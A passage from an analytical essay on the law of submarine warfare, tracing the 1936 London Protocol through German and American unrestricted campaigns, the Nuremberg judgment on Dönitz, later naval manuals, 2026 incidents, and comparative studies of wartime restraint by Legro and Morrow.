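British merchant ships entered the war without guns but with orders to report any submarine they saw. On 24 September Britain announced that it would soon arm them all. Three days later the Admiralty was planning to put depth charges on ships capable of 17 knots. On 1 October it announced that it had told merchant ships to ram submarines if they could, according to the copy of the Nuremberg judgment on the website PHDN.

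The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, a 1946 account based on the report of three US naval officers sent to study the trial, gives dates for most of the German steps. The date of the October order comes from Mallison and Mallison.

| Date | German step | British conduct Germany could cite |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1939 | Attack ships that used their radios when ordered to stop | Standing orders to report submarines |
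| 17 October | Attack enemy merchant ships without warning, though limits on attacking passenger ships remained | Plans to arm merchant ships; orders to ram |
| 29 October | Attack passenger ships under escort | Use of convoys |
| 17 November | Attack armed passenger liners | Guns on liners |
| 24 November | Declare a danger zone for neutral ships | Control of neutral trade with Germany |
| February 1940 | Deny neutral protection to ships bound for enemy ports | The same control of trade |

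The September order on radio responded to a real danger that the treaty had not addressed, not to the arming of merchant ships, which Britain announced the same day. The navy soon extended the order to ships that used their radios on sighting a submarine, before anyone had told them to halt. Every British captain had instructions to report submarines, so a ship that obeyed could now lose its protection before it had a chance to surrender.

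Retaliation is a more plausible explanation for the order of 17 October, because Britain had by then announced both the arming of merchant ships and the ramming of submarines. But that explanation is weakened by a German staff memorandum of 22 September, which recommended sinking darkened ships without warning, passing the order on by word of mouth, and writing in submarine logs that the target had looked like a warship. Dönitz and his chief witness later called this a young staff officer's idea that the navy never adopted. Even so, someone on the naval staff had proposed a secret breach of the rules two days before Britain announced that it would arm its merchant ships.

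The October and November orders on passenger ships are easier to defend. Both sides accepted that ships under escort could lose their protection, and Germany had waited nearly two months to attack them while the British army was crossing to France. The order on armed liners relied on a gap in Article 22. Germany could justify both orders without claiming that Britain had acted illegally.

War Order 154, which nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) dates to December 1939, directly breached the treaty. Dönitz told commanders not to pick up survivors or concern themselves with lifeboats, and added: "Weather conditions and the distance to land play no part." Under Article 22, those conditions determined whether a lifeboat counted as safe. Dönitz later said the order was meant to stop inexperienced captains from endangering their submarines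 to help people. Necessity was a serious argument near enemy aircraft, but under the treaty a commander who could not make people safe had to leave the ship alone. In the order, Dönitz justified harshness by citing Britain's aim of destroying Germany, and did not claim that Britain had refused to rescue Germans.

### Neutral ships and war zones

Neutral ships had not armed themselves against Germany, and most had not sailed in British convoys, so Germany needed another argument for attacking them. It said Britain was running an illegal blockade and controlling trade even inside neutral ports. The complaint had some basis, but German conduct did not fit a reprisal meant to change British policy. Submarines attacked neutral ships in European waters even before the November zone, although the American officers found no orders for those attacks. The German navy then allowed submarines to torpedo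 neutral ships without warning in the Bristol Channel and later along more of the British coast. Commanders could fire only when no one would see the torpedo's track, and they had to falsify their logs so that Germany could tell neutral governments that mines had sunk the ships. Britain could not respond to a reprisal it did not know about, so the secrecy is strong evidence of pretext. In February 1940 Germany also changed its justification from the danger zone to retaliation for the blockade.

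The United States made it easier for Germany to declare its zone of 24 November 1939. In 1916 it had forced Germany to return to the cruiser rules by threatening to break off relations. In 1939 it kept its merchant ships out of the waters around Britain, and the German zone covered the same area. Holwitt argues that American neutrality laws helped make unrestricted submarine warfare possible because they ensured that Washington would not defend its rights as a neutral. With American ships absent, German submarines were less likely to kill Americans and provoke another ultimatum.

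Britain abandoned restraint more slowly. On 8 May 1940 it announced an order allowing its forces to sink all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Printed copies of the Nuremberg judgment differ on whether the vessels were to be sunk "at night" (PHDN) or "at sight" (Robertson's, which marks the phrase as doubtful). Germany had been sinking British ships without warning for more than six months, so Britain had a better claim to be retaliating than Germany had had in October. But Germany had invaded Norway in April and was supplying its troops there through the strait. The military value of cutting that route probably explains the timing better than any single German violation. The actions of two other countries had again put neutral ships at risk.

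In August 1940 Germany declared a much larger operational zone around Britain and accepted no responsibility for ships or people harmed there. This changed little for British merchant ships, which submarines were already attacking without warning. For neutral ships, it made public what Germany had been doing in secret. That summer Britain also began denying port facilities across the Commonwealth to ships without a British warrant, to push neutral owners into trades that helped its war effort. Mallison and Mallison argue that neutral ships in these trades became lawful targets. But many owners had little choice, since refusing Britain meant losing access to its ports and cooperating exposed their crews to German attack.

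### Whether Germany meant to keep the rules

The training of German submarine commanders suggests that Germany did not intend to keep to the rules. Legro describes how Dönitz revived the First World War doctrine of attacking trade and taught commanders not to miss opportunities. They had so little practice in identifying lawful targets that the navy had to explain the procedures to them just before the war. Dönitz admitted at Nuremberg that he had plans ready and said the move away from the rules "had to come". The American officers who studied the trial concluded that Germany was prepared and eager to escape the treaty's limits, and so had an interest in portraying itself as the injured party.

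The same officers also noted evidence against a prewar plan for unrestricted submarine warfare. Prosecutors had almost the entire German naval archive but found no secret prewar plan for ruthless attacks on merchant ships. The officers thought it more likely that Dönitz was telling the truth about training under the prize rules than that the navy had destroyed every such record. Germany also had only about 26 oceangoing submarines, roughly a third of which could be on patrol at once, while Dönitz thought it needed 300. A country planning an immediate unrestricted campaign would have had good reason to build more first.

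However, because its fleet was small, Germany gave up little by following the rules. Legro notes that an unrestricted campaign at the start might have brought a few easy sinkings but no significant strategic advantage. Hitler could therefore sincerely want the rules kept in September 1939 without intending to keep them once they put Germany at a disadvantage. The navy's requests for more freedom became harder to refuse as hopes of a quick peace with Britain faded.

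Hitler's restraint depended on its political value, and once Germany declared war on the United States, he no longer had to worry about bringing it into the war. Less than a month later, in January 1942, he told the Japanese ambassador that he would have to order submarines to surface and shoot at lifeboats. Investigators found no evidence that he issued the order. According to a later affidavit by Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, then head of the navy, Hitler raised the idea again in May, and Raeder and Dönitz rejected it.

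### The American order

At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japan began its attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book, gives the time. The order came so quickly that it looks like retaliation, and Japan had provided a provocation when one of its submarines sank the unarmed American merchant ship Cynthia Olson within minutes of the start of the attack.

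Holwitt thinks officials in Washington probably did not know about the Cynthia Olson, but finds that they would have issued the order anyway. The navy had spent three decades planning to blockade Japan in a Pacific war, under War Plan Orange. In the year before the war, officers debated the ethics and strategy of unrestricted submarine warfare. Stark's wider plan, Plan Dog, called for an economic campaign to hold Japan back, and Holwitt argues that submarines could carry it out only by abandoning the rules. He concludes that the decision "was not made on a whim or in reprisal".

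Stark and his staff developed this strategy almost entirely within the navy. It contradicted the public statements of President Franklin Roosevelt and other American leaders, who had condemned Germany's submarine campaign, and of the State Department, which was still defending the traditional rules. Most submarine crews did not know about the strategy. Dick Voge, who commanded a submarine before the war, wrote that the order was "as startling as the Japanese attack" because crews had prepared for lawful warfare.

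The necessity claim was strong. Japan depended on ships for supplies, and under the U.S. Navy's prewar doctrine, submarines that followed the rules would have been almost useless against them. The doctrine prohibited submarines from even trying to stop a merchant ship sailing alone, because the ship might be armed. It allowed surprise attacks on convoys, clearly armed ships and troopships, but Japan did not organize convoys systematically until March 1944. Many Japanese merchant ships could therefore have sailed past American submarines unharmed.

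But the navy had written its own doctrine, and a less cautious one might have allowed something like Germany's restricted campaign of 1916, at least in waters with few Japanese aircraft. Holwitt's argument is therefore better evidence that the navy believed it had to abandon the rules than that no lawful campaign could have worked.

The United States also had less to lose than Germany had in 1917, because it did not risk drawing a powerful neutral into the war. In the Pacific, the only significant neutral traffic was Soviet ships crossing from North America to Siberia. Mallison and Mallison regard the danger to other neutral ships as mostly theoretical. By 1941 the European war had made unrestricted attacks familiar. Holwitt thinks the German campaign made the American one "seem permissible", although strategy was the main reason for it.

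Unlike Holtzendorff in 1917, the American planners were right about how badly sinking merchant ships would hurt their enemy. Faulty torpedoes and cautious commanders limited American submarines to 180 sinkings in the first year, but by the end of the war they had sunk 1,113 merchant ships totaling almost 4.8 million tons. Japan had started the war with about 6.3 million tons. After the surrender, its cabinet told parliament that lost shipping was the greatest cause of defeat. The blockade also contributed to severe hunger among Japanese soldiers and civilians.

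### Conduct without the rule

After governments gave up the rule, commanders had little guidance about what limits remained, and some still rescued survivors. On 12 September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the British troopship Laconia in the South Atlantic, then discovered that the ship had been carrying about 1,800 Italian prisoners. The commander took survivors aboard and promised not to attack ships that came to help, and Dönitz sent other submarines to assist. On 16 September an American bomber attacked U-156 while it was towing lifeboats and displaying a red cross. The next day Dönitz prohibited all rescue attempts, including giving survivors food and water.

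Dönitz clearly issued that order when he did because of the bombing, but Germany had prohibited most rescues since War Order 154. He had also objected during the operation when another submarine took English women and children aboard, because he had sent it to save Italians. The American attack ended an exception to German policy and gave Dönitz a reason to make the policy harsher.

American commanders faced similar uncertainty. On 26 January 1943 Dudley Morton of the submarine Wahoo had his crew fire on survivors and lifeboats from the transport Buyo Maru, arguing that soldiers who reached shore could kill Americans. Many of the people in the water were Indian prisoners of war. The sinking and its aftermath killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese, though Holwitt cannot say how many of them the gunfire killed. Morton's superiors did not discipline him. Later that year another commander, Slade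 Cutter, sank three small Japanese fishing boats in three days, and the result disgusted him. He asked Charles Lockwood, the admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet's submarines, what to do about such boats. Lockwood told him to follow his conscience, and Cutter stopped attacking them.

The navy never changed its written rules to match its orders. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on a war patrol carried written authorization for unrestricted warfare because the navy's official instructions still prohibited it. In April 1944, after more than two years of sinking Japanese merchant ships without warning, the navy issued a revised edition that still required submarines to obey Article 22.

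## How courts and lawyers treated the violations

In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg had to decide whether Dönitz had broken a rule that the American navy had also set aside. The judges were American, British, French and Soviet, and two of those four countries had ordered their own forces to sink merchant ships without warning.

### The judgment on Dönitz

The prosecutors charged Dönitz with waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 protocol. According to the copy of the judgment on PHDN, they argued that his submarines had attacked all merchant ships, enemy and neutral, from 3 September 1939. They accused Germany of hiding this behind "hypocritical references to international law and supposed violations by the Allies".

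Dönitz replied that the navy had stayed within the law throughout. He said he had loosened the prize code's limits only for ships that had given up their protection by sailing in convoy, refusing to stop, or using their radios on sighting a submarine. To defend the October 1939 order to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, he cited reports that British ships had guns and were attacking submarines on sight.

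The judges accepted part of this defense. They noted that Britain had armed its merchant ships, sailed them in convoys and ordered them to ram submarines. They also found that its orders to report submarines had made the ships part of "the warning network of naval intelligence". They declined, "in the actual circumstances of this case", to hold Dönitz guilty for his campaign against British armed merchant ships.

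That finding covers only British ships that carried guns, although the October order also applied to ships still waiting to be armed. It is not a ruling that the attacks were lawful. The British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, had argued that Britain armed its ships because of German attacks in the first months of the war. The judges instead traced the arming to Britain's 1938 handbook, so their account gave his argument little support.

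The Nuremberg judges ruled that Dönitz had violated the 1936 London Protocol by having neutral ships in war zones sunk without warning. They reasoned that its drafters had known about such zones and made no exception for them.

Otto Kranzbühler, the naval officer and lawyer who defended Dönitz, had argued that a general warning about a zone made individual warnings unnecessary. He also had to explain why submarines in some waters attacked unseen so that Germany could blame mines. In his closing speech in July, printed in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he said the secrecy confused British defenses but the decisive reasons were political, since admitting the sinkings might have brought Britain new allies. He argued, fairly, that hiding an act did not prove that Germany thought it illegal.

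The prosecutors also accused Dönitz of ordering his crews to kill survivors. The judges found the evidence insufficient, though they thought his orders were ambiguous and deserved "the strongest censure". They did find that he had ordered submarines not to rescue people. Kranzbühler defended this order as necessary, saying that a submarine with a clear deck needed at least a minute to dive and an aircraft could cover about 6,000 meters in that time. Monthly losses had risen from four or five submarines in early 1942 to 38 in May 1943. The May 1943 losses came eight months after the order banning rescue, so they cannot have been a reason for it, but aircraft were a real danger.

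The judges did not dispute the danger but wrote that "the Protocol is explicit", according to PHDN. If a commander could not rescue the crew, he could not sink the ship and "should allow it to pass harmless before his periscope". The US government had taken this position after the Lusitania, but its navy had abandoned it in December 1941.

The judges found these violations but wrote that Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of submarine law. They cited all the facts proved, particularly the British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels in the Skagerrak and answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. The ten-year sentence therefore rested on other findings. According to the judgment, also reproduced by TracesOfWar, the judges convicted Dönitz of waging aggressive war and held him partly responsible for Hitler's order to kill captured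 commandos, because he left it in force when he took over the navy.

### How the defense obtained Nimitz's answers

On 5 March 1946 Kranzbühler asked for permission to send Nimitz written questions about whether American submarines had attacked Japanese ships without warning and whether they had left survivors when rescue was dangerous. Maxwell-Fyfe objected that the answers would be irrelevant. Papers Past's *Grave Matter* reported him as saying that even if American submarines had done these things, the Americans might have had different reasons, such as retaliation.

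In the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, Kranzbühler says he believes the United States "acted strictly within the limit of international law" and that he is not trying to show otherwise. The London rule bound both countries, and both navies had faced merchant ships with orders to resist. Kranzbühler argued that such ships fell outside the rule. If the American navy had read the treaty the same way, he said, Germany's reading was correct and its conduct legal.

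The judges questioned this argument. The British president of the court, Sir Geoffrey Lawrence, asked whether American conduct was irrelevant because Germany and Britain were already attacking without warning when the United States entered the war. Kranzbühler answered that the Pacific was a separate theater where German forces did not operate, so Germany and Britain's conduct toward each other could not explain American measures there. The American judge Francis Biddle asked, "How can what any navy did show the proper construction of a law?" Kranzbühler replied that governments make international law by their acts as well as by treaties, and pointed out that the American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, had told President Truman much the same. Kranzbühler also argued that the term "merchant vessels" was ambiguous, the problem Schanzer had raised in 1922.

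The tribunal later allowed the questions. Nimitz answered that American submarines had attacked merchant ships without warning in announced war zones, sparing only hospital ships and ships with safe conduct, according to the Navy Department Library. The submarines generally did not rescue survivors if doing so meant undue danger or would keep them from their mission, though some provided food and rafts. He said submarines could not have stopped Japanese merchant ships because the ships were "usually armed and always sought to attack our submarines by any available means". Germany had defended its order of October 1939 in much the same way.

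### Why the breaches added nothing to the sentence

A successful *tu quoque* ("you did it too") defense, under which an accuser cannot call an act a crime after doing the same thing, would have led to an acquittal on these charges, but the judges found that Dönitz had violated the protocol. Kranzbühler had also disclaimed the argument in March, although he came closer to it in July when he cited Allied bombing of cities as evidence that the old protection of noncombatants had collapsed. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* nevertheless describes the result as the only time the tribunal accepted a *tu quoque* defense.

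He mainly argued that naval practice showed what the rule now meant. The judges came closest to accepting this when ruling on British armed merchant ships, but they relied on what Britain had done with its merchant fleet and did not mention American practice. On neutral ships and rescue, they relied on the text of the protocol. Nimitz's answers appear only in the paragraph on sentencing. If the judges had thought American practice changed the law, they would have had reason to discuss it in the ruling on rescue, where the two navies had acted similarly.

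The text best supports a third explanation, that the judges refused to punish only one side for something both had done. They were not excusing the German orders of 1939 as reprisals, because the Skagerrak order and the American campaign both came later. Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) gives a similar explanation. But the judges never stated such a principle, and they referred to "all of the facts proved", so they may also have weighed other considerations, such as Britain's arming of its ships.

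The tribunal showed only limited tolerance after the fact. It called the conduct illegal but attached no penalty to it. Kranzbühler had asked for more leniency, arguing that governments had decided against criminal punishment altogether when they left the 1922 piracy clause out of the 1930 treaty, but the judges still convicted Dönitz.

British courts continued to hear cases about survivors, including that of Karl-Heinz Moehle, who had briefed submarine commanders at Kiel. According to the law report *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946), an order not to rescue survivors was legal if rescue endangered the submarine, but an order to kill them was clearly illegal. This was more lenient toward submarines than the Nuremberg judgment. In May 1947 another British court tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who had commanded surface raiders. Legal Tools' *Trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell* lists charges that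 he sank merchant ships in two engagements without providing for survivors. Prosecutors evidently still thought failing to provide for survivors was worth punishing, at least when a surface ship was responsible.

### How the rule changed without repeal

Governments never repealed the 1936 protocol, and the Lieber Institute notes that they have made no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since. They did change the general law on rescue with the Second Geneva Convention of 1949. It requires each side to take "all possible measures" to find and collect the shipwrecked after an engagement, whereas the protocol's duty applied before the sinking.

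The current US naval handbook, as quoted by Just Security, requires submarines to rescue survivors to the extent that "military exigencies permit". If a rescue would cause "undue additional hazard" or prevent the submarine from completing its mission, the submarine should report the survivors' location at the first opportunity. Nimitz had described almost the same two exceptions in 1946. Lawyers thus wrote into official guidance a practice that the judges had refused to accept as an excuse for sinking protected merchant ships. But the guidance also covers the crews of warships, which a submarine may sink without warning. A similar limit also appeared in a 1907 convention, cited by Kranzbühler, that required navies to search for the shipwrecked only as far as military purposes allowed.

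Later manuals, which are not treaties, also widened the list of merchant ships that a navy may attack. The San Remo Manual, which international lawyers and naval experts completed in 1994, keeps the protocol's exceptions for ships that refuse to stop or resist a search and adds several more. An enemy merchant ship can become a target by sailing in a convoy with warships, helping the enemy gather intelligence, or carrying weapons that could damage a warship, though not light arms for defense against pirates. It can also become a target by contributing effectively to military action in other ways, such as carrying military supplies.

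The US handbook has a similar list but goes further. It allows attacks on enemy merchant ships that are part of the enemy's "war-sustaining" effort if following the 1936 protocol would put the warship in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. "War-sustaining" can include trade that pays for a war as well as trade that supplies an army. This makes necessity part of the rule, which the Nuremberg judges had refused to do.

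The Newport Manual, a more recent guide to naval law, also accepts that merchant ships can become lawful targets. As Just Security explains, neither it nor the US handbook requires an attacker to weigh the lives of a targeted ship's crew against the military gain, even if the crew are civilians. The law is unsettled on how an attacker should count passengers. The 1936 protocol protected passengers and crew equally, and a merchant sailor whose ship falls into one of the newer categories of lawful target has much less protection than the protocol gave.

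Much of this expansion follows the Nuremberg judgment. The judges noted that Britain had armed its merchant ships, sailed them in convoys and had them report intelligence, and then declined to convict Dönitz for attacking armed ships. The manuals make these British practices grounds for attack. The San Remo Manual also keeps the judges' limit on war zones. Under the manual, a country cannot escape its legal duties by declaring one.

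Tolerance of wartime violations is only part of the explanation. The 1936 text never settled how to treat armed ships, so later lawyers would have needed an answer even if every navy had tried to obey it. The "war-sustaining" clause is harder to explain as a way of filling that gap. It resembles the American campaign against Japan's shipping, for which the United States was not penalized.

### Submarine attacks since 1945

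The Lieber Institute's review of submarine attacks between 1945 and early 2025 found only three, by Pakistan in 1971, Britain in 1982 and North Korea in 2010. All three sank warships, so none tested the protection of merchant ships. Two led to widespread accusations of war crimes, even though the Institute considers all three targets lawful.

The next attack came on 4 March 2026, when the submarine USS Charlotte sank the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. At least 87 sailors died, and Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32. ABC News' *US sub sinks Iranian ship by torpedo in Indian Ocean* (2026) reports that the Pentagon described it as the first such attack since the Second World War, but this is true only of American submarines.

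Iran's foreign minister called the sinking of the IRIS Dena "an atrocity at sea", and the deputy foreign minister said the frigate was unarmed and returning from a ceremonial visit to India. In *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*, Kraska (2026) quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, boasting of it as a "quiet death". Kraska considers the attack lawful, as did the experts in the Associated Press' *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026). An enemy warship is a lawful target anywhere outside neutral waters, even if it is not fighting. LiveLaw's *Sinking A Warship, Testing A Charter* objects that the United States had not declared a blockade in the area. But blockades restrict trade, and a navy does not need to declare one before attacking a warship.

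Whether the Charlotte had done enough for the survivors was harder to judge. Just Security's analysis concludes that the submarine probably had not broken the law even if it never called for help, because the Dena had sent a distress signal and Sri Lankan rescuers arrived within an hour. The US military said it had planned for the rescue and that Sri Lanka had carried it out in accordance with the law. Governments and lawyers therefore still treat rescue after a submarine attack as a legal duty, though the duty depends heavily on circumstances.

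An attack on a merchant ship in September 2026 is more relevant to the cruiser rules, but its facts are less clear. It killed an Indian sailor on the Cape Dao, a ship flagged in Antigua and Barbuda, off Oman. *Indian sailor killed as two torpedoes hit merchant ship off Oman* (The National, 2026) reported two torpedoes, but the British maritime security service UKMTO described only an "unknown projectile", according to *India confirms one seafarer killed in Cape Dao attack* (ITLN, 2026). Surface vessels and aircraft can also launch torpedoes, so even the first account does not establish that a submarine was responsible. *Indian seafarer killed as MV Cape Dao torpedoed near Strait of Hormuz* (Nandkeolyar, 2026) reported that Indian officials and a seafarers' union demanded accountability. Because the attacker and weapon are unknown, the case cannot show how governments would judge a submarine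 that sank a neutral merchant ship today.

### What the trial can establish about motives

The Nuremberg record is good evidence of what the judges condemned and excused, and the later manuals show which excuses lawyers turned into rules. Neither can establish why navies broke the protocol. The judges had to decide whether Dönitz was guilty, so they did not need to decide whether Germany would have followed the rules if Britain had left its ships unarmed. They also excluded some evidence of Allied conduct. The American officers who studied the trial wrote that this evidence would have let Dönitz show that British submarines, like German ones, had put to sea before the war began.

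Some of the documents help to explain German decisions. In his closing speech, Kranzbühler discussed a naval staff memorandum of 15 October 1939, written two days before the order to attack enemy merchant ships without warning. Its drafters wanted to stay within international law in principle but thought Germany should take measures that could decide the war, even if they created new law. The drafters were arguing from necessity before the order was given, which weakens the explanation that it was only a response to British guns. By 3 September the staff had also prepared an order to attack without warning if enemy merchant ships were armed. The prosecutors thought this showed an intention to break the law from the start. Kranzbühler saw it as hurried planning for a war the navy had not expected, and compared it to Britain's 1938 handbook.

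Testimony is weaker evidence. A German lieutenant named Heisig testified that Dönitz had interpreted the order issued after the Laconia attack as permission to kill survivors, but Heisig had given the statement to help a commander on trial for shooting survivors. More than a hundred submarine officers, who also had reason to protect their service, signed a statement that they had not understood the order that way.

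Nimitz's answers have a similar limit. His point about armed Japanese ships may well describe what his commanders faced, but the American order came before he took command of the Pacific Fleet and followed from the prewar planning Holwitt traced.

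## Comparative studies of wartime restraints

Britain and Germany began the Second World War bound by the 1936 submarine protocol, and they promised each other not to bomb undefended cities or use poison gas first. Within seven weeks, Germany had ordered its submarines to attack British merchant ships without warning. The limit on bombing lasted about nine months. Neither country used gas against the other during the war. Because the same two governments faced the same stakes in all three cases, researchers can compare them to test explanations that they could not test from the history of submarines alone.

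### Three restraints in one war

Legro made this comparison to find out why only some accidents destroy a restraint. He tested four explanations. The first is friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that confusion makes accidents in war unavoidable. If so, restraints should fail wherever fighting is intense and information poor. The second is the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions frighten the other. In that case, restraints should fail where a surprise attack would give an advantage. The third is traditional organization theory, according to which all armed forces want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so they should escalate with any weapon they have practiced using. The fourth, Legro's own, is organizational culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that favors a forbidden method should treat an enemy accident as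 proof of bad faith, while one that dislikes the method should overlook it.

The British navy believed that battleships decided wars, and it trained its submarines to scout and to attack warships. Its first submarine accident of the war was consistent with that training, since the Triton mistakenly torpedoed another British submarine, the Oxley, on 10 September 1939. A week earlier, a German crew trained to attack trade had sunk the Athenia. On 12 December, the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine off. The Bremen was carrying troops, so the Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it from underwater.

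The Salmon's captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had stressed at the start of the war. By his account, orders mattered as much as culture. But the commander who sank the Athenia also had orders to follow the rules, so orders alone cannot explain why the two men acted differently.

Britain escalated first in the air war. On the night of 11 May 1940 its bombers struck the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and four days later the government approved a wider offensive. Germany had made its restraint conditional on Britain's, yet it did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly or that the British air force had acted on its own. Legro attributes this restraint to the German air force's view that its main job was to support the army, which was then advancing through France.

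Britain reacted differently to a German mistake. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed factories and refineries east of London and bombed the city instead, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and he had the crews sent to the infantry. The next day Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, called for retaliation, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended any restraint on bombing cities. The small scale of the German raid suggested an accident, and in July Churchill had already discussed bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date. Britain's air force had argued since the First World War that bombers could win a war by breaking civilian morale, so its leaders had a plan ready and a reason to use it.

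Accidents with gas did not lead to escalation, although planners in both countries thought gas was useful and worked best as a surprise. In Poland in 1939, mustard gas killed several German soldiers at a bridge. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered its use, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. Some 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers, many of them from contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the medical reports and did not use the deaths as an excuse to retaliate. At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. Legro takes the Anzio story from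 a wartime British propaganda official, not military records.

The German and British militaries both had cultural reasons to dislike gas. German doctrine depended on fast movement, and gas slowed attackers down and filled supply lines with special equipment. British army officers resented the civilian chemists who had arrived with gas in the previous war, and the British air force preferred to use the space in its bombers for explosives.

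Legro scored the four explanations on seven cases, three involving submarines and two each for bombing and gas. Culture predicted all seven outcomes, traditional organization theory three, and friction and the security dilemma two each. Legro took most of his evidence about culture from doctrine and plans, which guards against inferring a navy's beliefs from the behavior he wanted to explain. But he already knew the outcomes when he judged which beliefs mattered. He also had only seven cases, all from one war, and one of them, the sinking of the Oxley, did not break any restraint.

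### Culture and strategic need

A skeptic could argue that culture merely reflects what each country needed. On this view, Germany's navy believed in attacking trade because its enemy was an island that depended on shipping, and Britain believed in bombers because it had few other ways to strike Germany after the fall of France. Beliefs would then add nothing to an explanation based on military advantage.

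Legro's best answer concerns Japan. Until the late 1930s the British navy expected Japan to be its main opponent. Japan depended heavily on shipping, and Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight it in the Pacific. Strategic need therefore favored blockading Japan with cheaper submarines, but the navy's beliefs kept it from seriously considering or preparing such a campaign.

The evidence on bombing is less decisive. Some historians think Churchill attacked Berlin to draw German bombers away from British airfields. Legro replies that little direct evidence supports this and that the airfields were not yet in serious trouble on 24 August. He concedes that Hitler's hope of peace with Britain partly explains German restraint, but notes that even after that hope faded in July, Germany planned to bomb civilians only in retaliation.

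Fear of retaliation is a serious alternative to culture as an explanation for restraint in using gas. In 1942 the British army wanted to ignore Japan's use of gas in China because a British response might bring gas attacks on India. Legro points out that British commanders still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. That suggests they disliked gas for reasons beyond the immediate danger, but it does not show that dislike alone would have been enough to prevent its use.

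The American campaign against Japan, which Legro's comparison does not cover, is a problem for the cultural explanation. He lists the United States with Britain as a country whose navy neglected the submarine, yet the American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on its first day of war. Britain also allowed its forces to sink ships without warning off Norway in 1940, despite its navy's low opinion of such attacks. Culture seems to explain a government's reaction to an ambiguous incident better than its decision to break a rule deliberately. Legro's article covers only accidents and unintended escalation, so these two decisions limit the scope of his explanation without refuting it.

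### A century of wars

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied far more cases. His draft book chapters, circulated for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar at New York University, cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He split each war into pairs of enemies and scored each side's conduct toward the other in nine areas of law. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is a separate case from Germany's treatment of French prisoners.

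Morrow and his assistants scored how serious and how frequent violations were, and combined the two scores into four levels of compliance. Full compliance meant no reported violations, and high compliance meant minor violations or infrequent major ones. Low compliance meant major violations were common, and noncompliance meant they were so severe and frequent that the rule hardly mattered. The team also recorded who was responsible, how clearly the acts broke the law, and how good the evidence was. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent noncompliance.

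Enemies tended to comply with the laws of war to a similar degree. When Morrow compared the two sides in each area of law, their compliance was at the same level in 290 of 533 pairs, compared with about 174 if their conduct had been unrelated. Some of that similarity could come from fighting the same kind of war, so he also used a statistical model to control for the area of law, the intensity of the war, and the two sides' relative power. In that model, where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, a state's own compliance fell by about one level when its enemy went from full compliance to noncompliance.

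In the raw figures, ratification by both sides had little effect on conduct. States complied fully in 42 percent of cases when both had ratified the latest treaty and in 39 percent of the others. Joint ratification had more effect on how states responded to violations. In Morrow's model, it made these responses at least a quarter stronger, and in some comparisons more than twice as strong. A shared treaty can therefore deter a first violation and also make the reaction to one more severe. Britain and Germany had both accepted the submarine protocol in 1936, so Morrow's results suggest that a strong reaction was likely once either side appeared to break it.

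Morrow ranked eight areas of law by average compliance, and the table follows his order. He left out declarations of war because an enemy cannot reciprocate them. The last column shows how far apart the two sides were on the four-level scale, so a low number means they behaved alike.

| Area of law, best compliance first | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides did | Average gap in levels |
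|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 | 0.72 |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 60 | 27 | 0.61 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 | 0.36 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 | 0.61 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 | 0.64 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 | 0.69 |

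Morrow explains the ranking by how easily individuals can break each rule. Any armed soldier can kill a civilian or a prisoner, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it. Conduct at sea comes third because ships' captains make the decisions, and they are fewer and easier to control than soldiers.

The third-place category covers all naval conduct, including the seizure of merchant ships in port, and it includes wars in which submarines played no part. This may explain why it ranks so well despite the history of submarine warfare. Even so, at least one side broke the rules in 38 of the 50 pairs.

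The gap between enemies' conduct is also larger at sea than in any other area. In Morrow's data, only one side broke the rules in 22 of the 38 pairs with violations. This is weak support for the idea that naval rules usually fail through tit-for-tat erosion. Often the other side could not respond in kind. Italy, for example, had little chance to retaliate for Allied submarine attacks on its merchant ships in the Second World War. Part of the gap may also come from the coding, because Morrow assumed full compliance at sea where he had no evidence about one side. He made the same assumption about gas, even for countries that had no chemical weapons, which helps explain why gas is at the top of the ranking.

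### When violations begin

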